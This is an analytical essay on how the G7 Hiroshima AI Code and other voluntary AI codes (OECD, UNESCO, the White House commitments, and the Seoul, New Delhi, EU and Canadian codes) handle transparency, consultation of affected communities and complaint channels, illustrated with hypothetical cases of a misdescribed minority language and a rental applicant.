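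### How the OECD applies these duties to AI

The UN wrote its Principles long before chatbots, so developers might reasonably ask what the Principles require of an AI company. The OECD answered in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates to 19 February 2026. Due diligence here means a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to others, rather than risks to the company. The guidance is also voluntary, and its six steps run from setting company policy to remedying harm, with practical examples for developers, their suppliers and businesses that use AI.

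The examples contain most of what the Actions lack. When assessing serious risks, developers should consult potentially affected people "both prior to and during projects or activities that may affect them", and the OECD suggests letting some of these people take part in tests or review them. Developers should consult the same people when planning how to reduce a risk. After release, they should set up processes through which users and other stakeholders can "report problems and appeal system outcomes". An appeal, unlike a bug report, lets a person ask for a different result in their own case. The final step covers remedies such as compensation, apologies and, in some cases, shutting a system down.

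Consulting the people affected by a general-purpose model is difficult because it may have hundreds of millions of users and affect many more people, and the developer cannot foresee every use. The OECD concedes that a very large company may be unable to engage people at several stages for every system, and that consultation on a single product may be practical only in some high-risk settings. It suggests that such companies consult at a more general level and apply the lessons to individual products. It accepts trade secrets as a legitimate limit, but still expects good-faith efforts. These concessions seem sensible, but they also undermine the argument that consultation is impossible, because a developer can, for example, talk to a few tenants' organisations instead of every tenant.

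Critics disagree about how much inclusion the guidance offers. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* credits it with emphasising engagement with affected people at every step and covering matters that many parallel laws and standards miss. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions at the OECD. Its *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* objects that the guidance stops at "information sharing and consultation" and does not call for stakeholders to monitor risks or take part in decisions about reducing them. The objection about monitoring is slightly too strong, since the OECD (2026) recommends a plan that lets stakeholders "assess and monitor" a company's responsible-conduct processes. But TUAC's point about decisions is fair, because stakeholders can help devise a response while the company keeps the decision.

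The guidance also gives indirect evidence about the Hiroshima Code, because the OECD lists related provisions from other frameworks under each step. It lists UN Principles 22, 29, 30 and 31 under remedy, but nothing from the Hiroshima Code. Action 9 appears under no step, which fits the view that it has little to do with preventing harm. The lists are rough. The OECD warns that they do not establish equivalence, and they omit Action 3 from the step on public communication, where it plainly belongs. But the omission under remedy matches the text of the Code, and the OECD says generally that existing frameworks cover stakeholder engagement and remedy less fully than its own does.

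### Does the reference bring these duties into the Code?

The Code can reasonably be read as asking developers to consult the people their systems might harm. The G7 calls its list of Actions "non-exhaustive", so a duty missing from the list could still apply. The two documents named in the preamble are public and detailed, and the preamble uses "should", the same verb as most of the Actions. It is hard to describe a company that endorses the Code but never consults anyone its systems might harm as "in line with" Principle 18. Defenders of this reading can also cite the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which describes the Code's questionnaire as aligned with the AI guidance.

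The case against is stronger, mainly because of how the G7 arranged the text. The reference comes in the second half of a sentence about states, and the next line begins "Specifically, we call on organizations to abide by the following actions". Anyone using the Code as a checklist will start there. The OECD says it built the questionnaire around the 11 Actions. The words "such as" make the two documents examples of suitable frameworks, and "in line with" is looser than "apply". The sentence also covers only the private sector, although universities and public bodies may endorse the Code too.

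The wording of the Actions also suggests that the G7 did not mean to ask developers to consult affected people before release. The Actions specifically mention watermarks, bounties and insider threats, and the G7 could easily have added consultation by using the phrase in Principle 18. The Actions repeat other familiar duties, such as obeying the law and respecting privacy, which makes it less likely that the drafters left out consultation because they thought the reference already covered it.

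The reference is best read as a background expectation. Critics can fairly use it to argue that a developer with no consultation and no complaints process falls short of the Code's stated values, but it does not specify when the developer should consult, about what, or with whom. It also adds little legally or practically, because the UN Principles and, for multinationals, the OECD Guidelines already apply to companies that have never endorsed the Code.

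### An example: a community whose language a model misdescribes

Suppose 60,000 people speak a language with little written material online. Answers from a widely used AI model describe it as a dialect of the national language whose last speakers died in the 1990s. Local schools use a homework program built on the model, so the community's children read these claims. The model's developer has never spoken to anyone from the community.

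The speakers could ask to be consulted as relevant stakeholders under the Code's preamble. The developer could answer that it had consulted the national education ministry. Action 1 lists harmful bias as a risk, so the speakers could also ask whether anyone had tested how the model describes small language groups, and offer to write the test questions. The developer should give attention to the risk "as appropriate", but does not have to reply to them.

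Action 2 lets the speakers report the error, since the G7 encourages developers to help outsiders report "issues and vulnerabilities". However, its sentence about access for diverse stakeholders mentions only vulnerabilities. A false statement about a language is clearly an issue, but it is doubtful that it counts as a vulnerability, because software engineers normally use that word for security flaws. If the speakers asked for a reporting form in a language they read well, the developer could reply that the clause doesn't cover their request.

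A community association might get its best response under Action 9, which names education among its priorities. The association could propose a dictionary or a set of recorded lessons, but the developer might fund the project generously and still leave the false description in place. Action 11, on data quality, helps a little because the association could supply better sources.

The UN Principles would support much more specific requests. The UN mentions linguistic minorities among the groups whose rights may need particular attention. Under Principle 18, the speakers could ask the developer to consult them, through an interpreter if necessary, before it launches its next model. If the developer could not reach them, it should consider consulting a credible independent expert, perhaps a linguist who works with the community. Under Principles 29 and 31, they could ask for a complaints process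 with a timetable, progress updates and a solution that both sides accept. They would not have to prove that the error violated a human right. If the developer accepted that it had caused harm, Principle 22 would support a request for a correction and perhaps an apology.

If the developer were a multinational and ignored them, the association could take the case to the National Contact Point in the developer's home country. The office could offer mediation and use its final statement to recommend a correction, but it could not order one.

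The speakers might have to wait even under the UN Principles. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once may start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to reverse. A community of 60,000 is small compared with the model's total audience, and the developer may have hundreds of other languages to consider. The speakers could reply that companies should pay special attention to marginalised groups, and that children who grow up reading that their language is dead may stop speaking it.

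## Which earlier principles do these duties come from?

Most of the wording on disclosure in the G7's Hiroshima Code closely follows a set of promises that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. The G7 says in the preamble that the Code builds on the OECD AI Principles, and some of its phrases do come from them. The choice of source matters to people harmed by an AI system, because the OECD wants them to have the information they need to challenge its results, and neither the White House promises nor the Code contains such a provision.

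### The OECD AI Principles

The Principles form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five of them are for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in building, running or deploying AI systems, and another five recommendations are for governments. None is legally binding. The G7 issued the Code before the OECD revised the text in November 2023 and May 2024, so the Code's drafters worked from the 2019 version. Three of the Principles concern transparency and inclusion.

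Under Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, stakeholders should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as "advancing inclusion of underrepresented populations" and reducing inequality. Inclusion here mostly means sharing in the benefits of AI. The OECD's (2024) review of the Principles' first five years also lists public consultations under this heading, but these were on government policy. Austria, for instance, involved more than 160 experts and civil society organisations in its national AI strategy. In Action 9 of the Code, the G7 kept the OECD's phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy" AI but replaced the references to underrepresented groups and inequality with ones to climate, health and education.

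Principle 1.3 concerns transparency and explainability. In the 2019 version, AI actors should provide "meaningful information" for four purposes:

1. to give people a general understanding of AI systems;
2. to make stakeholders aware when they are dealing with one, including at work;
3. to enable those affected by a system to understand the outcome;
4. to enable those adversely affected to challenge the outcome, using plain information on the factors and logic behind it.

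Action 3 of the Code repeats the words "meaningful information" but is meant for different readers, since the G7 wants the reports to be clear to deployers and users. Action 7 contains a weaker version of the second purpose. The OECD says AI actors "should" make stakeholders aware, and it defines stakeholders as everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, "directly or indirectly", which includes a rental applicant. The G7 only encourages developers to tell users, and it doesn't mention the workplace.

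Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. A related provision on traceability was under Principle 1.4 in 2019, and the OECD moved it to 1.5 in 2024. Traceability means keeping records that let someone later reconstruct how a system came to behave as it does. Action 1 of the Code uses almost the same words on this as the OECD, covering datasets, processes and decisions, and is the Code's clearest borrowing from the Principles. But the OECD wants the records to allow analysis of a system's outcomes "and responses to inquiry", whereas the G7 wants them "in support of such testing". The G7 wording leaves out inquiries, such as an applicant's question about her rejection.

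In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 (2019), which includes countries outside the OECD such as China, India and Brazil, welcomed non-binding principles drawn from the OECD text. In the annex containing those principles, the G20 supported the five for AI actors but only took note of the recommendations to governments. Every G7 country belongs to both the OECD and the G20, so their governments had twice accepted the provision on challenging an outcome before they wrote the Code.

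### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, is mainly for governments but also offers guidance to all AI actors. The G7 does not mention it in the Code, and the two texts share little distinctive wording. It is more useful as a comparison than as a source because it shows what else the G7 could have used.

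Under UNESCO's transparency provisions (paragraph 38), people should know when a decision relies on AI and be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff at a company or public body who can "review and correct the decision". UNESCO is far more specific about complaints than the G7, although a principles document is usually vaguer than a code of conduct. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, welcomed "the rights assigned to those affected by AI systems" and said the EU's draft AI Act sorely lacked such language.

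UNESCO also goes further than the Code on disclosure. It says transparency may require sharing code or datasets when an AI system seriously threatens human rights (paragraph 39), and it calls for whistle-blower protection (paragraph 43). The Code contains neither provision, and Action 4 protects intellectual property without an exception for such cases. UNESCO accepts, though, that transparency must sometimes give way to privacy, safety or security.

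UNESCO considers the participation of different stakeholders necessary throughout a system's life, and calls for "meaningful participation by marginalized groups, communities and individuals" (paragraph 47). Its list of stakeholders includes human rights institutions, anti-discrimination bodies and youth groups, whereas the Code's preamble leaves "other relevant stakeholders" undefined. However, the Code's clauses, though less detailed, make clear whom they address, while UNESCO does not specify who should organise this participation. If a community that a developer had ignored quoted the paragraph, the developer could reply that this was a task for governments.

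### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the US government (American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the commitments and the administration's promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7 issued such a code about three months after the July commitments.

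The sixth commitment is on public reporting. The table sets it beside Action 3.

| Element | White House, commitment 6 | G7, Action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | The same words |
| Occasion | "all new significant model public releases within scope" | "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" |
| Tests | "the safety evaluations conducted" | Evaluations "conducted for potential safety, security, and societal risks", and for risks to human rights |
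| Limits | "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use" | The same 13 words, plus the system's "capacities" |
| Effects | "the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias" | Effects and risks to safety and society, such as bias, discrimination, threats to privacy and effects on fairness |
| Attacks by testers | Results of tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment" | Results of tests "conducted to evaluate the model's/system's fitness for moving beyond the development stage" |

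The last four elements come in the same order in both texts, and the drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at that order independently. There are other long matches, including 27 consecutive words from the first commitment that Action 1 repeats in its passage on hacking risks.

The G7 asked developers to add human rights, discrimination and privacy to their reports and to keep the reports up to date. It left out an exception that let companies withhold some test results, such as those for dangerous capabilities, when publishing them would be irresponsible. It also dropped the limit on which models were covered. The companies' promises had applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

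But the G7 also weakened the duty itself. The companies "commit to publish" reports, which "should include" the four kinds of content, while under the Code developers "should" publish them and the contents are only examples. The G7 weakened the duty on reports of faults in the same way. The companies committed to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses, or to including AI in their existing bounty schemes, while Action 2 encourages developers to "consider" such schemes.

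One explanation for the softer verbs is that the seven companies were making promises for themselves, whereas the G7 was writing for organisations that had agreed to nothing. This reasonably explains "should", but not "for example", which could be left out of a recommendation as easily as out of a promise. It also doesn't explain why the Code uses "commit" for assessing risks and for safety research.

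The origin of the wording also helps explain who benefits from it. In the sixth commitment, the companies accept that "users should understand" the systems they use or interact with, but do not mention other people affected by those systems. The White House put the commitment on bounties under the heading "Security", which is probably why Action 2 suits a security researcher better than a tenant with a complaint. However, the G7 widened Action 2 slightly by adding users and a "diverse set of stakeholders".

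### The Hiroshima Guiding Principles

The G7 based the Code on its own Guiding Principles. An October 2023 draft of these principles, *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (G7, 2023), already contains the 11 subjects. The G7 published the final version, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, on the same day as the Code, and the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the two together.

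The provision on training data became weaker at each stage. In the draft, its heading included data "controls and audits". Organisations were to support "appropriate transparency of training datasets" and commit to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material. The final Principles drop the audits and the commitment but keep the sentence on transparency. In the Code, transparency is one of several measures that developers "could" choose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her books therefore has a better argument under Principle 11 than under Action 11, but a developer that had endorsed only the Code could answer that it had never promised to follow the Principles.

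Other changes made the text stronger. The draft of Principle 3 gave transparency as the only aim of public reporting, and the final version adds that reporting should help to "increase accountability". The Principles call for "meaningful information" without defining it, and only the Code lists the four kinds of content. The clause in Action 9 about working with civil society and community groups is in neither the Guiding Principles nor the White House commitments, so the G7 seems to have added it while expanding the Principles into the Code.

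The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, from December 2023, keeps the same 11 headings but qualifies them with the phrase "when and as relevant and appropriate". Its twelfth principle also encourages relevant actors to share information about new risks.

### Clause by clause

The table traces the main provisions on transparency and inclusion into the Code, using the 2019 numbering for the OECD Principles. The UNESCO rows show differences in content and do not imply that the G7 worked from that text.

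| Earlier provision | Source | Place in the Code | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each significant release | White House 6 | Action 3 | Carried over, with more specific content but a weaker verb |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | White House 2 | Action 4 | Carried over and extended to incidents and the public |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | White House 4 | Action 2 | Weakened from a commitment to something to "consider" |
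| Mark AI-generated audio and images | White House 5 | Action 7 | Extended to other content, but only "where technically feasible" |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | OECD 1.3 | Action 7 | Weakened, and limited to users |
| Help affected people understand an outcome | OECD 1.3 | Action 3 | Replaced by clarity for deployers and users |
| Help people challenge an outcome | OECD 1.3; UNESCO 38 | None | Dropped |
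| Keep systems traceable | OECD 1.4 | Action 1 | Carried over for testing; answering inquiries dropped |
| Be accountable for how systems function | OECD 1.5 | Action 5 | More specific about internal processes; general statement dropped |
| Include underrepresented groups and reduce inequality | OECD 1.1 | Action 9 | Mostly dropped in favour of global challenges |
| Involve marginalised groups throughout a system's life | UNESCO 47 | Preamble, Action 9 | Weakened to unspecified consultation and joint projects |
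| Support transparency of training data | G7 Principle 11 | Action 11 | Weakened to an option |

The provisions that became more specific mostly concern technical work or a company's internal organisation. The G7 weakened or dropped nearly all the provisions written with affected people in mind.

### The missing provision on challenging a result

The words "appeal", "redress" and "remedy" do not occur in the Code, and "challenge" occurs only in the sense of a global problem. The nearest thing to a provision on contesting a result is in the preamble, where the G7 includes "due process" in a list of values that organisations should respect. Due process normally includes a chance to be heard, but none of the 11 Actions turns it into something a developer should do. (The preamble's reference to the UN Guiding Principles, which do cover complaints, is too loose to fill the gap.)

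The October draft of the Guiding Principles also lacks this provision, so it was not cut at the last minute. The drafters may never have decided to remove it. If they started from the White House text, which lacks it too, the provision would have been absent unless they chose to add it.

Disclosure serves a different purpose under the OECD's wording than under Action 3. The OECD's wording covers information about a single result. If a landlord turned down an applicant, she would learn in plain language what counted against her, perhaps a two-year gap in her rental history, and could then explain the gap. Action 3 covers information about a whole system at the time of its release, such as how often it makes errors or how its scores differ between groups. The landlord can use this to decide whether to rely on the model, and a public authority can use it to decide whether to look more closely.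 A long system card can fully satisfy Action 3 without including any information about the applicant's own case.

Information about the whole system can help her indirectly. If a developer reported that its model often confuses people who share a surname, a tenants' association could tell its members to ask for a manual check. But someone would have to find the report, understand it and connect it with her case.

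The G7's wording on who the information is for may draw partly on the EU's AI Act, which was still a bill in October 2023. The OECD summarises the Act as requiring information that lets users "interpret system's output and use it appropriately", which is very close to the wording of Action 3. Like an instruction manual, such information is written for whoever operates the product.

Developers can fairly object to the OECD's approach because nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model produced a particular answer, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. In 2024 the OECD itself limited the duty to explain factors and logic to cases where this is "feasible and useful". Explainability appears in the Code only as a subject for research, under Action 1.

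But the OECD did not apply that limit to the separate provision on challenging an output. This makes sense, because a person can often contest a result without a full explanation of the model. If the applicant learns which documents the model read, she can point out that one of them belongs to someone else. UNESCO's procedure likewise depends mostly on a staff member with the power to correct the decision.

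### Does a code for developers need such a provision?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa present the Code as a practical step beyond the older principles. They trace the values to the OECD and UNESCO texts and group the Code with later attempts to turn those values into guidance that organisations can apply, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. This describes the provisions on testing and reporting well, but it fits badly with the treatment of people who want to contest a result, where the older texts are more practical.

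The two scholars also classify Actions 3 and 4 as "stakeholder engagement", meaning clear communication with stakeholders and accountability to them. Both Actions are mostly about sending information out, so the label makes the Code sound more consultative than it is. They add that the Code builds on 11 of the 12 Guiding Principles and excludes the twelfth. The dates suggest that the twelfth is missing only because the G7 published it a month after the Code.

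The best defence of the omission is that a code for developers need not repeat duties that other documents already set for other actors. In its principles for all AI actors, the G7 recognises that actors "will have different responsibilities". The landlord makes the decision, holds the applicant's file and can change the result, while the developer of the underlying model doesn't know the applicant exists. The OECD Principles still apply to both the landlord and the developer. The OECD's examples of how countries let people seek redress also support this defence, because they are national or EU rules and largely concern whoever makes the decision. Norway's Public Administration Act, for instance, requires public bodies to explain decisions about individuals, which helps people complain and appeal.

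This is a good reason not to make the developer handle every complaint, but it does not justify leaving the subject out. If the G7 had meant to assign the duty to deployers, it would naturally have put it in the document for all AI actors, but it is missing there too. The landlord also cannot tell an applicant what the model is likely to have misread unless the developer has told him about its typical mistakes and enabled him to record what went into each assessment. A short addition to Action 3, asking developers to give deployers what they need to explain and correct results, would respect the division of roles.

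The defence also depends on there being a separate deployer, and often there is none. OpenAI, for example, both develops its models and runs ChatGPT. If ChatGPT falsely tells strangers that a named man has a criminal record, he has no separate deployer, such as a landlord or employer, to complain to. Only OpenAI can correct the output, and it has no duty under the Code to hear his complaint.

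## How do other voluntary codes treat the same duties?

None of the other main voluntary codes would require OpenAI to answer that man's complaint either, but they fill some of the Hiroshima Code's other gaps. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models' risks. The EU's 2025 code sets deadlines for providing information and specifies who should receive it. In New Delhi in 2026, companies promised to test their models in neglected languages. Canada's code is more direct about training data than the Hiroshima Code.

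### Seoul: reporting on the company's own conduct

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 companies on the first list. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an archive of AI policy documents, lists most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

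Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted that same February. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which severe risks a company tests for, how much risk it would refuse to accept, and what it would do if a model exceeded that limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 such policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The deadline probably encouraged companies to publish, although a few, such as Anthropic, had policies before Seoul.

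The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that largely repeats the White House promises of 2023. The list includes public reports on a system's abilities and limits but doesn't specify what they should contain, so it leaves out bias, discrimination and privacy.

The main transparency duty in the Seoul commitments is clause VII, under which companies "will" provide public transparency on how they carry out the six earlier clauses. Those clauses cover assessing risks, setting limits, staying within them and making people inside the company responsible. Clause VII concerns what the company did, whereas a report under Action 3 of the Hiroshima code describes a system. The Hiroshima duty starts with a release, but clause VII also covers the risk assessments that the Seoul companies agreed to make before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

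A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This improves on the Hiroshima Code's unqualified instruction to safeguard intellectual property, because a company that treats a bad test result as a trade secret should be able to explain why secrecy matters more than the public's interest in the result. However, each company makes that judgment itself. It is also unclear whether a company must consider the societal benefit when it withholds information because of risk. If not, it could withhold almost anything about a dangerous model, since nearly any detail might slightly help someone misuse it.

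Companies should still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". AGORA's copy defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. An American developer would therefore share this information with the US government, even if most of the people its model might harm lived in Nigeria or Brazil. The clause doesn't specify which details companies should publish and which they should share only with trusted actors. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, addresses that question for the period before training begins, when a company has plans for a model but no test results.

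Clause VIII is the closest thing to an inclusion duty. It commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety frameworks are good enough, and checking whether they follow them. Its examples of outsiders are governments, civil society, academics and "the public".

The words "if at all" in clause VIII mean that a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so. This requirement still has some value, because under the Hiroshima Code a reader cannot tell whether a silent developer consulted no one or just didn't mention it, and few companies would want to publish that the public has no role in their risk assessments. But clause VIII only requires a company to describe its practice. A company could satisfy it without reaching even the lowest of the five degrees of inclusion, since few affected people will ever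 read a safety framework.

Clause II also omits the public, whose input arguably matters most there. Under the clause, companies should use "input from trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, to set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable". How likely a disaster has to be before the risk is intolerable is partly a question of values, and the people who would suffer the disaster have a stake in the answer. Companies must still explain how they chose the thresholds, so outsiders can object afterwards.

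### New Delhi: usage data and neglected languages

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, during its AI Impact Summit. By then the summits' focus had moved far from catastrophic risk. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the declaration from the first summit, in 2023, and none in the Delhi declaration. It also counts 13 companies behind the commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

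The transparency commitment concerns how people use AI. According to ThePrint's news-agency report *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), companies will publish statistics from "anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. "Taxonomized" means sorted into categories, for example by occupation or type of task. Companies can publish the figures themselves or contribute them to an international project.

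No earlier code includes a commitment to publish this information, which only the companies have. An economist can learn a good deal from such figures about whether accountants in Kenya use chatbots to draft letters or to replace junior staff. But the figures describe what customers do with a model, not what the developer does or how often the model fails its users. If a landlord used a model to screen applicants, the figures might count that use under property management, but they would not count the applicants. One stated aim of the commitment is to "help advance adoption", so companies also have a commercial reason to publish.

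Under the inclusion commitment, companies will evaluate their systems "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and work with "local ecosystems" to develop and apply tests for underrepresented ones. They can choose the tools, the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the AI systems to test. The text, as ThePrint reports it, does not require them to publish the results. A developer could therefore publish how many people in Bihar use its model without disclosing test results that show it performs poorly in their languages.

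*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports mixed reactions at the summit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hopes they will lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complains that child safety, national security and loss of control over AI came up constantly in the corridors but not in the official outcome. His description of the text is fair, but the Seoul commitments already covered severe risks, and no earlier code for developers had said much about languages.

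The commitments would have little follow-up of their own beyond the Geneva deadline. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD has since updated its questionnaire to include a question on usage data and a tick-box on language testing. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for "moving beyond surface-level inclusion" in multilingual models.

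### Does testing in a community's language include the community?

A developer can test a model in a language without including the people who speak it. For example, an engineer could translate an English test by machine, run it and record a score.

A test translated from English would probably also be a poor one. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), written by people at civil society and university groups, gives the example of health questions. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a translated test may leave out the questions that Indian patients ask about it. The paper also cites a Microsoft Research survey that found that some languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark.

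The New Delhi wording goes beyond translation because it has companies develop tests with local ecosystems, but an "ecosystem" could be a university, a start-up or a ministry. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is working on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations active in India. Partners like these may understand the speakers of an Indian language far better than a developer in San Francisco does, but the commitment doesn't require them to consult any speakers.

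A test called Samiksha is closer to real inclusion. Bhatia and colleagues report that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, built it with community health workers in India, who know how people in their areas look for medical information and what obstacles they face. The workers told the developers which terms people use and how long they like an answer to be. This is at least consultation on the five-degree scale, and it may count as helping set priorities if the workers also influenced which subjects the test covered.

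A community of 60,000 people whose language a model wrongly describes as dead would get less from the commitment than it might hope. The developer chooses which languages to cover and could reasonably start with those that have 60 million speakers. Even if it included this community's language, it might test only whether the model can hold a conversation in it. The speakers would first want to test what the model says about their language when asked in the national language, because that is where it claims the last speakers died in the 1990s. A conversation test would not reveal this error.

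Companies should be free to test models in many languages without waiting to consult the communities that speak them. Most people who use a model in their own language want it to work, and would rather have a correct answer about their medicine than a seat on a panel. The world has about 7,000 languages, and if developers had to consult every community before testing, they would probably test fewer. Even a crude translated test can show that a model produces nonsense in Santali. But testing is not a form of consultation, and a community may have wishes that test scores can't reveal. Some communities may not want a company to have recordings of their elders at all.

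The final essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues traces the problem to a still earlier stage. It argues that inclusion depends on who produces and digitises a language and who helps create the data, and it calls for more investment in the communities and institutions that make good datasets possible. That aim is sensible, but it is mostly a job for governments and funders rather than something a code for developers could secure.

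Bhatia and colleagues demand that companies publish the results of their own language tests and tell the communities that helped them what improved and by how much. A code could easily include both demands. Without the second, a community cannot know whether its work changed anything.

### The EU code: more for the regulator than for the public

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Union published on 10 July 2025, is the only one of these codes backed by a binding law, the AI Act. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then confirmed the code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign get "more legal certainty" and less paperwork than those that prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission will focus its enforcement for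 signatories on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm.

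The chapters give different readers very different amounts of information. The table shows the main items. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and downstream firms are those that build products on them.

| Information | AI Office | Downstream firms | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of how the company built the model | On request | The parts meant for them, and more on request | Companies only consider publishing it |
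| Safety framework, for the most advanced models | In full | No duty | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Safety report on each of those models | In full, by the time of release | No duty | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents involving those models | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty | No duty |

The duties towards the AI Office are much firmer than anything in the Hiroshima Code, which sets no deadlines. The duties towards the public are in some ways weaker. Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code calls for a public report on every significant release, while an EU signatory need publish a summary only for its most advanced models, and can remove commercially sensitive details. (The Act separately requires a public summary of training data.)

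This arrangement makes some sense because a regulator, unlike journalists or tenants' associations, can read trade secrets without leaking them to competitors, demand more if an answer is thin, and punish a company that lies. The firm that makes the landlord's screening software is also better off than under the Hiroshima Code, since it can ask the developer for information it needs to understand the model and should normally get it within 14 days. But everyone else has to trust that the AI Office is asking good questions, and cannot easily check without seeing the answers.

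The safety chapter goes a little further on inclusion than the Hiroshima Code. It mentions surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information on a model's risks, including its effects on vulnerable groups. It also mentions regular dialogue with affected people as a way to monitor a model after release. However, these are options in long lists, and a company could choose literature reviews and bug bounties instead.

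Only copyright holders get a complaints channel that the company has to deal with. A novelist who believes a developer has broken its copyright commitments can write to a designated contact, and the company should handle her complaint fairly and within a reasonable time. A rental applicant has no equivalent channel. The drafters covered copyright complaints because the AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy, but the process they included also shows that a code for developers can feasibly include one.

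### Who took part in drafting the EU code

The EU code had by far the widest participation in drafting. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, quotes Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, as saying that more than 1,000 stakeholders took part. Independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text. They went through three drafts and missed a May 2025 target, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss.

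The count of a thousand participants, though impressive, doesn't measure how much influence each had. The companies that would have to follow the code attended separate workshops with the chairs as well as the general meetings. This is defensible, because they know best what is workable, but it gave them a kind of access that most civil society groups lacked. People who might lose a flat or a job because of a model were unlikely to take part directly, since commenting on three long technical drafts takes time and expertise, so at best organisations spoke for them.

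Although many outsiders helped to shape the code, it also contains no firm inclusion duty, so signatories can follow it without consulting any outsiders.

Canada's government also consulted "innovators, researchers, and civil society stakeholders" in the summer of 2023, according to its *Question Period Note*. It announced the finished code that September, so the process was much shorter.

### Who signed the EU code, and who refused

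Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list later grew to 28 full signatories, then shrank to 21. The eight names that disappeared, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, are not well-known model developers. The large companies all stayed, so the shorter list probably covers nearly as much of the market.

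Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. But according to the code's text, quoted by Paul Weiss, it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For transparency, signing only that chapter is close to refusing, although the chapter does commit xAI to reporting to the AI Office and, in some cases, publishing summaries.

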